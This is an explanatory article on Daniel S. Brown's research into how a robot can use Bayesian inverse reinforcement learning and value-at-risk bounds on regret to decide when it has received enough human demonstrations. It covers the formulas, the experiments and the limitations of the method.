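# Daniel S. Brown on how a robot can tell when it has seen enough demonstrations

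## The problem, and the first answers to it (2000 to 2007)

In learning from demonstration, a person teaches a robot a task by performing it or by guiding the robot's arm, instead of programming each movement. This leaves open how many demonstrations the robot needs. Daniel S. Brown, a computer scientist at the University of Utah, has worked on that question since at least 2017. In his research statement, *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust AI Systems*, Brown imagines a robot that watches how he likes a dishwasher loaded and can tell when it has seen enough to do the job safely. Counting demonstrations is not enough, because someone could put twenty mugs on the top rack and never show the robot what to do with a wooden spoon.

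*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024) proposed that the robot keep a probability distribution over the goals the person might have, and use it to compute an upper bound on how far its behavior could fall short of the best possible behavior. The robot then asks for demonstrations until that bound is low enough. The method builds on ideas that date from 2000 to 2007.

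### States, policies and rewards

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At every step the world is in some state s, the robot takes an action a, and fixed probabilities determine the next state. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. A reward function R gives each state a score, which stands for what the person wants. The return adds up the scores along the way and discounts the later ones:

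R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward twenty steps away counts about 36% as much as the same reward now. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return.

Writing down a reward function is harder than it sounds. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remarked that they could drive competently but did not believe they could specify a reward function for driving well. Too many things trade off against each other: following distance, speed, pedestrians, the curb. They therefore assumed a weighted sum of k features,

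R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s),

and Brown's papers follow them. For the dishwasher, one feature might record whether two glasses touch, and another whether a plate faces the spray. The robot can measure the features, but it does not know the weights. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a feature can itself be a nonlinear function of the state, so the weighted sum costs little in generality. It does require that somebody has picked the right features.

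### Inferring the reward from behavior

Reinforcement learning derives a policy from a reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from observed behavior and infers a reward function that would explain it. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal and found that there are a great many, a difficulty they named degeneracy. One is the function that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Brown's lecture slides, *Inverse RL and Reward Learning*, give less trivial cases. If rewards of +1 for one kind of square, −1 for another and 0 for the rest explain a path across a grid, then rewards of +10, −10 and 0 explain it equally well.

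Multiplying a reward function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, never changes which policy is best. This part of the ambiguity therefore doesn't affect the robot's choice of policy, though it makes performance harder to measure. Other ambiguities can affect that choice. A driver who steers around a pothole shows that potholes are worse than clear road, but not how far the driver would go to avoid one, and the best route on the next road may depend on that.

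More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that even perfect information about optimal behavior does not identify the reward function. They show that if an agent's objective also favors some randomness in its actions, an observer can recover the reward by watching the agent act under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. A household robot will rarely see such varied demonstrations. Waiting until the reward is certain is therefore a poor stopping rule. The robot may never become certain, and it may not need to if one policy does well under every reward function that is still plausible.

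### Bayesian IRL

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) put a probability distribution over reward functions instead of searching for a single one, and treated each demonstrated action as evidence.

It begins with a prior, the distribution over reward functions before any demonstration. A uniform prior treats all reward functions within some range as equally likely. Ramachandran and Amir suggest other priors for when more is known, such as a Gaussian or Laplacian prior when most states have rewards near zero. Brown's two papers on performance bounds use the uniform prior.

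Next comes the likelihood, a model of how a person with a given reward function would act. Let Q(s, a) be the return the person can expect under R from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Then

P(a | s, R) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β·Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all the actions b available in that state. This is the softmax rule. Better actions are more probable, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the best action. At β = 0 the choices are random; as β grows, the best action becomes nearly certain. The model assumes that the person's policy stays the same throughout, so the probabilities of the separate state-action pairs multiply. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the distribution once the robot has taken the demonstrations D into account:

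P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) · P(R).

Suppose the robot is learning where mugs go, and two candidate reward functions start with equal probability. Under candidate A, mugs belong on the top rack, with Q = 1 for the top and Q = 0 for the bottom. Under candidate B, the person keeps the top rack for glasses, so Q = 0 for the top and Q = 1 for the bottom. The person puts a mug on top. With β = 2, the probability of that action is e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.88 under A and about 0.12 under B, so the posterior probability of A rises from 0.50 to 0.88. With β = 5 it would rise to 0.99, and if the person's hand had slipped, the robot would be nearly sure of the wrong candidate. If the person instead puts a dinner plate on the bottom rack, and A and B agree about plates, the two likelihoods are equal and the posterior stays at 0.50, even after twenty plates.

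Brown's papers fix the length of the weight vector at 1 because, in this formula, doubling every reward has the same effect on the likelihood as doubling β. Without a fixed scale, the two would be impossible to tell apart.

With real-valued weights, there are infinitely many candidate reward functions, and the constant that would make the posterior sum to one is hard to compute. Ramachandran and Amir therefore sample from the posterior using Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that draw samples by a random walk. Their sampler, PolicyWalk, starts from a random reward function and finds its optimal policy. At each step, it proposes a small random change to the reward and revises the policy if the change has made some other action better. The sampler moves to the new reward function if its posterior probability is higher. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the ratio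 of the new posterior probability to the old, in which the constant cancels. After many steps, the sampler has visited each region of reward functions roughly in proportion to its posterior probability, and the visited functions serve as the sample.

Ramachandran and Amir proved that, under a uniform prior and with rewards suitably scaled down, the number of steps this takes grows only polynomially with the number of states. On random problems of 10 to 1,000 states, their reward estimates were more accurate than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm, and the resulting policies performed better. However, the method is computationally demanding because each new sample requires solving a planning problem. In small problems, a few revisions of the previous policy are usually enough, but Brown says that computing one posterior requires solving hundreds or thousands of reinforcement learning problems,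 and he calls such methods intractable at scale.

In the 2007 paper, Ramachandran and Amir used the posterior to choose a policy. They proved that the policy with the lowest expected loss is optimal for the average reward function under the posterior. They did not use the posterior to evaluate a policy, and a policy with a low expected loss can still have a small chance of a very large loss.

### Regret

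A policy can be graded by its regret, which is the expected return of the best policy minus the expected return of the robot's policy, both under the person's true reward function. Regret is also called expected value difference (EVD) in the IRL literature. If the best way of loading the dishwasher earns a return of 10 and the robot's way earns 9, the regret is 1.

The size of a regret of 1 is hard to judge because the units of reward are arbitrary. Multiplying every reward by 100 raises the regret to 100 without changing what the robot does. Trinh and colleagues therefore divide regret by the gap between the best policy and one that picks actions uniformly at random. If the random policy earns 5 in this example, the normalized regret is 1/5, or 0.2, on either scale. Normalized regret runs from 0 for an optimal policy to 1 for one no better than random.

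The robot cannot do this calculation, because every term depends on the true weights, which it does not know. It also cannot substitute its single best guess at the reward. If it chose the policy that is optimal under that guess, its regret under the guess is zero no matter how many demonstrations it has seen.

### The first guarantees

Abbeel and Ng found a way to guarantee low regret without knowing the reward. For each of the k features, they compute the discounted total that a policy can expect to collect. They call this list of k numbers the policy's feature expectations, μ. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the policy's expected return is the same weighted sum of these totals, w·μ. Two policies with nearly the same μ therefore have nearly the same expected return whatever the weights are, so the robot can keep its regret low by matching the person's feature expectations.

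Their algorithm does this in rounds. Each round, it finds the weights under which the expert beats all the robot's policies so far by the widest margin, computes the optimal policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It stops when the margin is at most ε. The robot can then mix the policies in the collection so that their combined totals lie within ε of the expert's.

What remains uncertain is the expert's own μ, which the robot has to estimate by averaging over m demonstrated trajectories. Here Abbeel and Ng use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of m independent observations is likely to stray from the true mean, given only the range of the observations. After rescaling by 1 − γ, each feature total lies between 0 and 1, and the chance that its average is off by more than τ is at most 2·exp(−2τ²m). They allow for an error in any of the k features by adding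 up the k chances, reserve half of ε for estimation error, and solve for m. To come within ε of the expert's return with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ).

The promise is relative to the expert, so it amounts to a bound on regret only if the expert is optimal. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, objected that an apprentice who matches a poor expert will be equally poor. They recast the problem as a game in which the robot picks a policy and an opponent picks the weights that make it look worst next to the expert. If one knows in advance which features are good and which are bad, the robot can end up better than its teacher. Setting aside approximation errors elsewhere in the algorithm, their guarantee needs

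m ≥ 18 / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ).

The 18 appears because they allow only a third of ε for the sampling error, which multiplies the count by nine. But they drop the factor k in front, so their formula is better when there are more than nine features.

Trinh and colleagues worked out what the two guarantees demand on a common set of small gridworlds (simulated grids that a robot crosses square by square), at 95% confidence and for regret thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5:

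| Demonstrations needed | at 0.1 | at 0.2 | at 0.3 | at 0.4 | at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | 1,624,056 | 406,014 | 180,451 | 101,504 | 64,963 |
| Syed and Schapire | 3,654,126 | 913,532 | 406,014 | 228,383 | 146,166 |

For comparison, the slides by Brown put the 2024 test at 17 demonstrations for a threshold of 0.1 on a simple gridworld.

The formulas reproduce every figure in the table with k = 4, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05. At a threshold of 0.1, ε(1 − γ) is 0.005, and one over its square is 40,000. Multiplying by 2k = 8 gives 320,000, and multiplying by the logarithm, about 5.08, gives 1.62 million. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% would increase this only to about 2.14 million. Greater precision or a longer horizon raises the count much more, since halving either ε or 1 − γ quadruples it.

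The comparison somewhat favors the newer method, because the old formulas bound raw regret while the 2024 paper's thresholds refer to normalized regret. Under Abbeel and Ng's scaling, the gap between the best policy and a random one can be at most 1/(1 − γ) = 20, so a normalized regret of 0.1 could correspond to a raw regret as large as 2. Even with that most generous conversion, the old formulas require about 4,060 demonstrations, more than anyone would give to teach a robot to load a dishwasher. Each of those demonstrations is also a whole trajectory, whereas a demonstration in the 2024 gridworld tests is one state and one action.

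In practice, the robot learned from less data than the guarantee required. In Abbeel and Ng's experiments on a 128-by-128 grid, a few trajectories brought its performance close to the expert's. In a driving simulator, two minutes of demonstration were enough for it to learn each of five styles, one of which was hitting as many cars as possible. Abbeel and Ng could judge the driving only by eye, because they had no true reward to score it against. The guarantee is loose because it relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the observations and so must hold even for the most erratic data within that range.

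Brown and Niekum add two criticisms of bounds built on feature totals. First, the totals record where the demonstrator went but not which actions they chose or rejected, which is the evidence the softmax likelihood uses. Second, the guarantee has to hold for the worst possible weights, however improbable the demonstrations have made them. A person who carefully spaces out wine glasses almost certainly does not enjoy breaking them, but the 2004 and 2007 formulas require enough trajectories to cover that possibility too. Brown and Niekum's own bound, on the value-at-risk of regret, uses reward functions sampled from the Bayesian posterior, where such preferences carry very little weight.

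## The 2018 bound on how badly a learned policy could do

As a doctoral student at the University of Texas at Austin, Brown worked out this bound with Scott Niekum. They posted it in 2017 and published it at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2018. One of their examples is a hospital robot that has learned from human demonstrations to lift patients from their beds. Before people rely on such a robot, they should have an upper limit on how much worse its way of lifting could be than the best way. If the limit is too high, the robot can ask for more demonstrations.

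### Regret under many possible rewards

The robot cannot compute its regret under the person's true reward function, but it can compute its regret under any particular reward function. It therefore runs Bayesian IRL on the demonstrations and draws N reward functions R₁, …, R_N from the posterior. It treats each Rᵢ in turn as the true one, finds the best policy for it, and computes

Zᵢ = (best policy's expected return under Rᵢ) − (robot's expected return under Rᵢ).

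Then it sorts the N regrets and takes one near the top as its bound. All N regrets are for the same robot policy under different reward functions. A policy that is optimal for the most probable reward function may do badly under others that are nearly as probable, and the sorted list shows how badly. The same test works for a policy that didn't come from the demonstrations, such as one an engineer wrote by hand.

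The bound is on the α-value-at-risk of regret, or α-VaR, a measure of risk used in finance:

ν_α = the smallest z for which P(Z ≤ z) ≥ α.

If the 0.95-VaR of a dishwasher robot's regret is 0.3, there is at least a 95% probability under the posterior that the regret is no more than 0.3. The value-at-risk would be the same whether the regret in the remaining cases was 0.31 or 30. Brown and Niekum note that conditional value-at-risk, which averages over the worst cases, could be used instead.

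They measure regret in raw units of reward. They require the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1 so that those units are comparable from one sampled reward function to the next.

### Allowing for sampling error

The method has two probability settings. The first, α, sets how bad a case the bound should cover. The second, 1 − δ, is the confidence that the bound is not too low because of finite sampling. Running the sampler longer reduces only the sampling error. With a million samples, the estimate of the 0.95-VaR would be almost exact, but the posterior probability of a larger regret could still be 5%. Lowering the value-at-risk itself takes a better policy or more informative demonstrations.

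To see which regret to pick from the sorted list Y₁ ≤ … ≤ Y_N, suppose first that the samples are independent. Leaving ties aside, each one falls below the α-VaR with probability α. The number that do so follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. The jth smallest regret is high enough to serve as a bound if at most j − 1 samples fall below the α-VaR. Hence

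P(ν_α ≤ Y_j) = Σ C(N, i) · αⁱ · (1 − α)^(N−i), summed from i = 0 to j − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. The robot takes the smallest j for which this probability reaches 1 − δ.

With 100 samples and α = 0.95, the obvious choice would be the 95th smallest regret. It turns out to be too low more often than not:

| Regret used as the bound | Probability that it is at least the 0.95-VaR |
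|---|---|
| 95th smallest | 38% |
| 96th | 56% |
| 97th | 74% |
| 98th | 88% |
| 99th | 96% |
| 100th (the largest) | 99% |

For δ = 0.05, the bound is therefore the 99th smallest regret. With too few samples, even the largest regret is not an upper bound with 95% confidence, because all N samples lie below the 0.95-VaR with probability 0.95^N. This probability first drops below 5% at N = 59, so the 0.95-VaR requires at least 59 samples. The 0.99-VaR requires at least 299.

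Nuclear engineers use the same rule to decide how many simulations to run. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, confirm that 59 runs can be enough, but warn that the result tends to be well above the true 95th percentile. More samples reduce the excess. On average, the largest of 59 independent samples is at about the 98th percentile, while a bound from 500 samples is between the 96th and 97th.

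Brown and Niekum used a normal approximation to the binomial sum, and Trinh and colleagues later wrote out the exact sum. Both give the 99th regret in the example. The approximation is unsafe for very small samples because it would give the largest of 30 regrets as a 95% bound, when the actual confidence is 79%. In their grid experiments, Brown and Niekum ran the sampler for 10,000 steps, discarded the first 100 and kept every twentieth sample from the rest. This leaves about 495 samples, and with that many the approximation is off by only one place in the list.

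The assumption of independence matters more. A Markov chain produces each reward function by making a small change to the last, so neighboring samples resemble each other. Vats, Robertson and colleagues explain in *Analyzing MCMC output* (2019) that the draws are neither independent nor identically distributed, and that keeping only every mth draw weakens the correlation but still leaves a Markov chain. They recommend computing an effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would give the same error. If 495 correlated samples carried only as much information as 50 independent ones, they would fall short of the 59 that a 95% bound on the 0.95-VaR requires. The binomial formula does not include corrections for this correlation, such as the confidence intervals for chain-based quantiles in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Estimation of Quantiles* (2012), so the 95% is approximate. It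 also assumes that the chain has run long enough to reach all the probable reward functions. Vats and colleagues point out that diagnostics can reveal a failure to converge but can never prove convergence.

### Tests on grids and a simulated highway

Brown and Niekum generated 200 random worlds of 9 by 9 cells. Each cell had one of eight terrain features, and for each world they drew the true reward weights at random. A move went in the intended direction 70% of the time and sideways otherwise. Each demonstration was an optimal trajectory of 100 steps. They counted a bound as accurate if it was at least as high as the robot's true regret, which they could compute because they had set the reward.

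In one version of the test, the robot learned its policy with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, so that Brown and Niekum could compare their bound with Syed and Schapire's guarantee. They turned that guarantee around to give the regret it allows for a fixed number of demonstrations:

| Average upper bound on regret | 1 demonstration | 5 | 9 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95-VaR | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
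| 0.99-VaR | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

By their calculation, the older bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to come down to 0.94, the level that the 0.95-VaR bound reached with one.

The three figures for the older bound are of no use to the robot. The absolute values of the weights add up to 1 and each cell has a single feature, so the rewards of two cells differ by at most 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, no policy can have a regret above 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and a robot could guarantee that limit without seeing any demonstrations. The published figures also seem too high. The formula in the paper's appendix gives about 102 for one demonstration, not 142.59, and about 11,800 demonstrations to reach 0.94. The correction halves the number of demonstrations needed to reach 0.94, but the older bound is still useless at this scale.

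Brown and Niekum also tested the new bound on deliberately poor policies, which they made by changing the optimal policy's action to a wrong one in up to 64 of the 81 cells. With nine demonstrations, the bounds were accurate more than 95% of the time. With only one, every bound except the 0.99-VaR bound became less accurate as the policy got worse.

A driving simulator provided a test without a true reward function. The robot saw one demonstration of 100 steps, in which a car changed lanes at random but never hit another car or left the road. It then had to rank three policies. One avoided collisions but preferred the right-hand lane, one stayed on the road and ignored other cars, and one stayed on the road and tried to hit them. For comparison, Brown and Niekum computed a worst-case bound from feature totals, which is the largest gap between the policy and the demonstration in any one feature.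 The results are averages over 20 runs:

| Policy | Collisions | 0.95-VaR bound | Feature-total bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, prefers right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Seeks collisions | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The feature-total bound ranked the safe driver last because that driver spent much more time in the right-hand lane than the demonstrator had, and lane features are active far more often than the collision feature. The value-at-risk bound ranked the three drivers correctly, because the demonstrator's choices made a dislike of collisions probable and a strong preference about lanes improbable. Its ranking is more informative than its values, since the bounds for a driver that never crashes and one that crashes constantly were close together, at 0.85 and 1.09.

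### What the confidence depends on

The 98% accuracy on the grids comes from favorable conditions. Brown and Niekum drew each world's true weights from a uniform distribution and used the same distribution as the method's prior. When the prior and the demonstrator model match how the data were generated, the true reward function is like one more draw from the posterior. The policy's regret under that function should then stay within the 0.95-VaR in about 95% of worlds, or slightly more with the allowance for sampling error. The test confirms that the computation works but doesn't check whether a real person's preferences resemble a draw from the prior.

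The older guarantees are stronger here because they use no prior or posterior. Whatever the true weights are, at least 95% of the possible sets of demonstrations will lead to a policy within the stated distance of the expert. The value-at-risk bound holds with 95% probability only on average over the reward functions that the prior allows for, and it may hold much less often for a person with unusual preferences. So the comparison between 0.94 and 142.59 is between a bound that relies on several assumptions and one that relies on few. The newer bound is useful because of its extra assumptions, but its reliability depends on them.

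Both approaches assume known features. Syed and Schapire's theorem accounts for features that cannot express the true reward exactly, but the value-at-risk bound does not. In their theorem, an error of at most ε_R in any state's reward adds up to 2ε_R/(1 − γ) to the shortfall, or twenty times ε_R when γ = 0.9. With the value-at-risk bound, a dishwasher robot that has no feature for wood can have a narrow posterior and a low bound even though its policy ruins wooden spoons.

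Brown and Niekum tested the assumption about how rational the demonstrator is, which they expressed as a parameter c. They set c to 100 for perfect demonstrations, then had the demonstrator choose a random action 20% of the time. With c = 50, the bound was often lower than the true regret because the robot learned from the random actions as if they were deliberate. Values above 1 and up to 10 gave highly accurate bounds that were still tighter than the one from feature totals. Earlier work on expert demonstrations had used values between 25 and 500, so a robot with a setting in that range could be badly overconfident about a careless teacher. Setting c too low is safer than setting it too high, but it loosens the bound, so the robot needs more demonstrations. Brown and Niekum left open how to choose c for a particular person.

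The simulated demonstrator made minor and serious mistakes equally often, contrary to the softmax model, but the bound still held once c was low enough. Brown and Niekum also removed duplicate state-action pairs from the demonstrations because a pair that appeared many times could dominate the posterior, even though under the model each repetition is new evidence.

Even with the right assumptions, the robot needs a good approximation to the posterior. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) compared two fast approximations, their own and an earlier one by Chan and van der Schaar, with an MCMC sampler on 100 random grids. Intervals meant to contain a state's true reward 90% of the time did so 89% of the time with MCMC and 90% with their own method, but only 52% with the earlier one. A value-at-risk computed from the earlier method's narrow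 posterior could easily be too low.

### Choosing what to ask

Brown and Niekum also used the bound to improve a policy. In a small grid, a single demonstration showed that red cells were worse than white ones, but not by how much. The robot changed its action in one state at a time, always making the change that most reduced the 0.99-VaR, and ended with a policy that avoided red. The policy based on the most likely reward function took more risk, because under that function red was only slightly worse. The slides for their February 2018 talk list "demonstration sufficiency" among the applications of the bound. They list choosing questions to reduce the value-at-risk as future work.

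Brown, Cui and Niekum took up those questions in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), first presented in October 2018. Their method, ActiveVaR, computes a separate value-at-risk for each state s. For every sampled reward function, the robot compares the best return possible from s with the return its current policy would get from s. The robot asks the person what to do in the state with the highest value-at-risk, adds the answer to the demonstrations, samples the posterior again and repeats. It stops when every state's value-at-risk is below a threshold ε.

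This was already a stopping rule based on performance, and Brown and colleagues knew of no earlier one. But their experiments measured how quickly errors fell as the robot asked questions, not whether it stopped at the right time. They recognized that a threshold in raw reward units is hard to choose, and suggested dividing regret by the best policy's return. Adding a constant to every reward changes that ratio, and the ratio doesn't work when the best return is zero or negative. The 2024 paper's normalized regret avoids both problems.

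In an earlier method by Lopes, Melo and Montesano, the robot asks about the state where it is least sure which action the expert would take. In one example grid, the robot using that method asked a second question next to a blue cell. With ActiveVaR, it asked about a yellow cell instead, because every route from the states next to blue crossed blue, so knowing how bad blue was could not have changed the robot's policy. In random 8-by-8 grids with 48 features, ActiveVaR reduced regret faster than the Lopes method or random questions.

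In other tests, the robot showed the person a path of eight steps, and the person marked the good and bad parts. ActiveVaR learned less per question than ARC, a method by Cui and Niekum that picks the path expected to be most informative. But ActiveVaR took 0.01 seconds to choose a question, while ARC took 866 seconds, too long for a person to wait. ActiveVaR's advantage over random questions was modest in these grids, where the robot could learn something from almost any state. In a grid where few states were informative, random questioning needed on average 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst-case regret below 0.01.

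Brown and colleagues also taught a robot to set a table. It had to place a vase in the center without putting it on top of any of four other objects, or put a spoon in a bowl among six distracting objects. The robot generated 50 random arrangements and asked a simulated teacher with a known reward function about the one with the highest 0.95-VaR, measured as the distance between its own placement and the teacher's. Over 100 trials, these questions led to smaller errors than random ones, and the bound stayed above the actual worst error while tightening with each demonstration. The researchers then tried the learned preferences on a physical robot.

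In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) found a weakness in how ActiveVaR chooses which state to ask about. A state's regret includes regret from later states, so the robot may ask about a state too early in the path. In their example, the robot must choose between rewards of +2 and −2 in a first state and between +10 and −10 in a second, without knowing which action earns which reward. When the discount factor γ is above 0.8, ActiveVaR asks about the first state, because its regret includes most of the second state's. If γ = 0.9 and the robot is equally likely to start in either state, expected regret is 10.5. Asking about the first state reduces it to 9.5, while asking about the second reduces it to 1.

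They nevertheless call ActiveVaR "a strong option", and their experiments support this. On 8-by-8 grids where the robot could start anywhere, ActiveVaR roughly matched their own methods, which choose questions by expected information. On 10-by-10 grids with only two possible starting points, it did worse than a method that gives more weight to the states the robot is likely to visit.

All these experiments used small problems or simple placement tasks, because MCMC is too slow for larger ones. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues combined ActiveVaR with their faster approximation in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, and this combination learned much faster than choosing questions at random. But their approximation is less reliable for the worst cases under the posterior, which a value-at-risk bound depends on. On the random grids, they trained policies to do well in the worst 10% of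 cases. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the optimal one 100, policies trained with the approximation scored 50 in these cases, while those trained with MCMC scored 62.

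## The test for enough demonstrations (2022 to 2024)

Brown and Tu Trinh of the University of California, Berkeley, posted a first version of the sufficiency test in November 2022, the same year Brown moved from Berkeley to Utah. Haoyu Chen, from Utah's mathematics department, joined them for the expanded version, which Trinh and colleagues presented in March 2024 at HRI, the main conference on human-robot interaction. Brown's CV lists the paper as a best paper finalist.

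The 2018 bound was used to evaluate a policy the robot had already learned. In the new method, the robot recomputes the bound after every demonstration and stops asking for more once the bound is low enough. ActiveVaR had also stopped at a threshold, but it checked each state separately and in raw units of reward. Trinh and colleagues applied the threshold to the whole policy, in units that do not depend on the scale of the reward, and measured how often the robot stopped at the right time.

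### What counts as enough

The person chooses a regret threshold ε and a confidence level α. The demonstrations D are sufficient when

P(regret(π, R*) ≤ ε | D) ≥ α,

where π is the robot's policy and R* is the person's true reward function. The probability is over the reward functions in the robot's posterior, so the condition is the same as requiring the α-VaR of regret to be at most ε.

Regret here means normalized regret, or nEVD. In symbols, with V*, V^π and V^rand for the expected returns of the best, the robot's and the random policy under a reward function R,

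nEVD(π, R) = (V* − V^π) / (V* − V^rand).

Suppose the three returns are −4, −6 and −24. In a task that never ends, with a discount factor of 0.9, adding 1 to every reward adds 10 to every return. Normalized regret stays the same under this change, as it does under a change of scale:

| Reward function | Best | Robot | Random | Regret | Normalized regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −4 | −6 | −24 | 2 | 0.1 |
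| All rewards times 10 | −40 | −60 | −240 | 20 | 0.1 |
| All rewards plus 1 | 6 | 4 | −14 | 2 | 0.1 |

A person can therefore set a threshold without knowing the units of the reward, but they still need some idea of how bad a random policy would be. A random driver crashes almost at once, so a policy with a tenth of that driver's regret could still be dangerous. In a task where random behavior does little harm, a threshold of 0.1 might be stricter than necessary.

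### How the robot applies the test

Before the lesson, the robot works out which place in a sorted list of N regrets to use as its bound, following the 2018 rule. After each new demonstration, it goes through these steps:

1. It updates the posterior and uses MCMC to draw reward functions R₁, …, R_N.
2. It finds the most probable reward function and adopts the policy that is optimal for it.
3. Under each Rᵢ, it computes the expected returns of the best policy, its own policy and the random policy.
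4. It turns these into N normalized regrets, sorts them and reads off the bound.
5. If the bound is above ε, it asks for another demonstration. Otherwise it stops.

Trinh and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which a robot has to reach a starred cell. White cells carry a small penalty and red cells a large one, but the robot doesn't know this. After two demonstrations, it has little evidence about how the two colors compare. Its policy does badly under some reward functions that are still probable, so it asks for more demonstrations. After two more, the posterior is narrow enough for it to stop.

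Checking after every demonstration weakens the protection against sampling error. Each check has up to a 5% chance of putting the bound below the true value-at-risk. Repeated looks at the data invalidate a guarantee designed for a single analysis at a fixed time, according to *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022), a paper on monitoring experiments while they run. If the value-at-risk stayed just above ε for ten checks and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false stop would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. This is close to the worst case, because an error large enough to end the lesson is very unlikely when the value-at-risk is far above ε. Stopping when it is only just above ε does little harm.

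In *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing*, Howard and Ramdas (2019) constructed bounds on quantiles that hold at all times simultaneously, whatever rule decides when to stop. The bounds do not carry over directly to the robot, because they assume that all samples come from one fixed distribution and the robot's posterior changes with each demonstration. A cruder remedy is to divide the 5% among the checks. For a lesson of at most 25 demonstrations, each check would get 0.2%, and the minimum number of independent samples for a bound on the 0.95-VaR would rise from 59 to 122. The extra samples would take little computation compared with running the sampler at all.

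Even with more samples, it would be unclear whether the robot can trust the posterior itself when it chooses when to stop. It can if the person's reward function really is like a draw from the prior, because the posterior depends only on the demonstrations and not on why they ended. De Heide and Grünwald (2017) studied the same question for hypothesis tests in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*. They found that results could become unreliable when researchers chose a prior for convenience and then asked about particular true values instead of an average over the prior. The uniform prior in the 2024 paper is this kind of prior. If a person has unusual preferences, checking often gives the robot more chances to stop after demonstrations that happen to mislead it.

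### Improvement over an existing policy

Sometimes the robot already has a usable policy, such as one that the manufacturer installed or one that a person trained for a related task. Trinh and colleagues therefore offer a second criterion, percent improvement over a baseline:

(V^π − V^base) / V^base.

The robot computes this for every sampled reward function and takes a value near the bottom of the sorted list as a lower bound. It stops when that bound exceeds the improvement the person asked for.

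The formula fails when the baseline's return is negative. If the baseline earns −10 and the robot earns −5, the robot has halved the loss, but the formula gives 5/(−10), or −50%. If the robot earns −20, twice the loss, the formula gives +100%, and the robot could stop with a policy much worse than the one it started with. Negative returns are common in tasks built on penalties, like the grid with red and white cells. Dividing by the absolute value of the baseline's return would correct the sign, but the result would still become very large when that return is close to zero. Dividing by the gap between the best and the random policy would avoid both problems. The 2022 version allowed for this, since it first stated the criterion with an unspecified normalization factor and then set that factor to the baseline's return.

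In simulations, the robot's decisions under this criterion scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The wrong sign would not show up in these scores, because the same formula defines both the robot's estimate and the true improvement it is judged against.

### Tests with simulated teachers

The 2022 version covered two simulated tasks with discrete states and perfect demonstrations. Trinh and Brown named continuous tasks, imperfect teachers and human participants as the next steps, and the 2024 paper includes all three.

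The discrete tasks were a gridworld with four terrain features and a looping road with traffic. The continuous ones were Lunar Lander and Lavaworld, in which a person guides a robot smoothly to a goal around a pit of lava. The simulated teacher picked a state at random and showed the best action in that state or, in the continuous tasks, the best trajectory from it.

For comparison, Trinh and colleagues adapted two stopping rules from supervised learning. With the convergence rule, the robot stops when its policy has stayed the same over a set number of consecutive demonstrations. With the held-out-set rule, it sets aside one in every three to seven demonstrations and stops when its policy matches all the ones it set aside. Neither rule estimates regret. A person could satisfy the convergence rule by loading twenty plates in a row without showing the robot a mug.

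They scored the decisions with the F1 measure,

F1 = TP / (TP + ½(FP + FN)).

TP counts the stops at which true regret was at most ε, FP counts the stops that came too early, and FN counts the times the robot kept asking although its regret was already low enough. The measure weights the two kinds of error equally. Ninety correct stops and ten errors score 0.95, whether the errors are premature stops or unnecessary requests. For a robot that lifts patients, premature stops would matter far more than unnecessary requests.

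In the discrete tasks, the new test scored close to 1.00 at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.5. Across all the tasks, its F1 scores were significantly higher than those of the convergence rule, but not significantly different from those of the held-out-set rule. It needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the held-out-set rule in the discrete tasks, and the reduction was much larger in the continuous ones. The convergence rule needed a median of 12% fewer demonstrations than the new test in the discrete tasks, but it often stopped too early to be useful. In the continuous tasks, it needed more demonstrations than the new test. Trinh and colleagues believe this is because the demonstrations in those tasks leave more doubt about the true reward, so the robot's best estimate of it varies widely.

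The comparison somewhat favors the new test, because F1 measures every stop against a regret threshold that only the new test uses. But a person who cares about performance would want a rule that can use such a threshold, and the other two can't.

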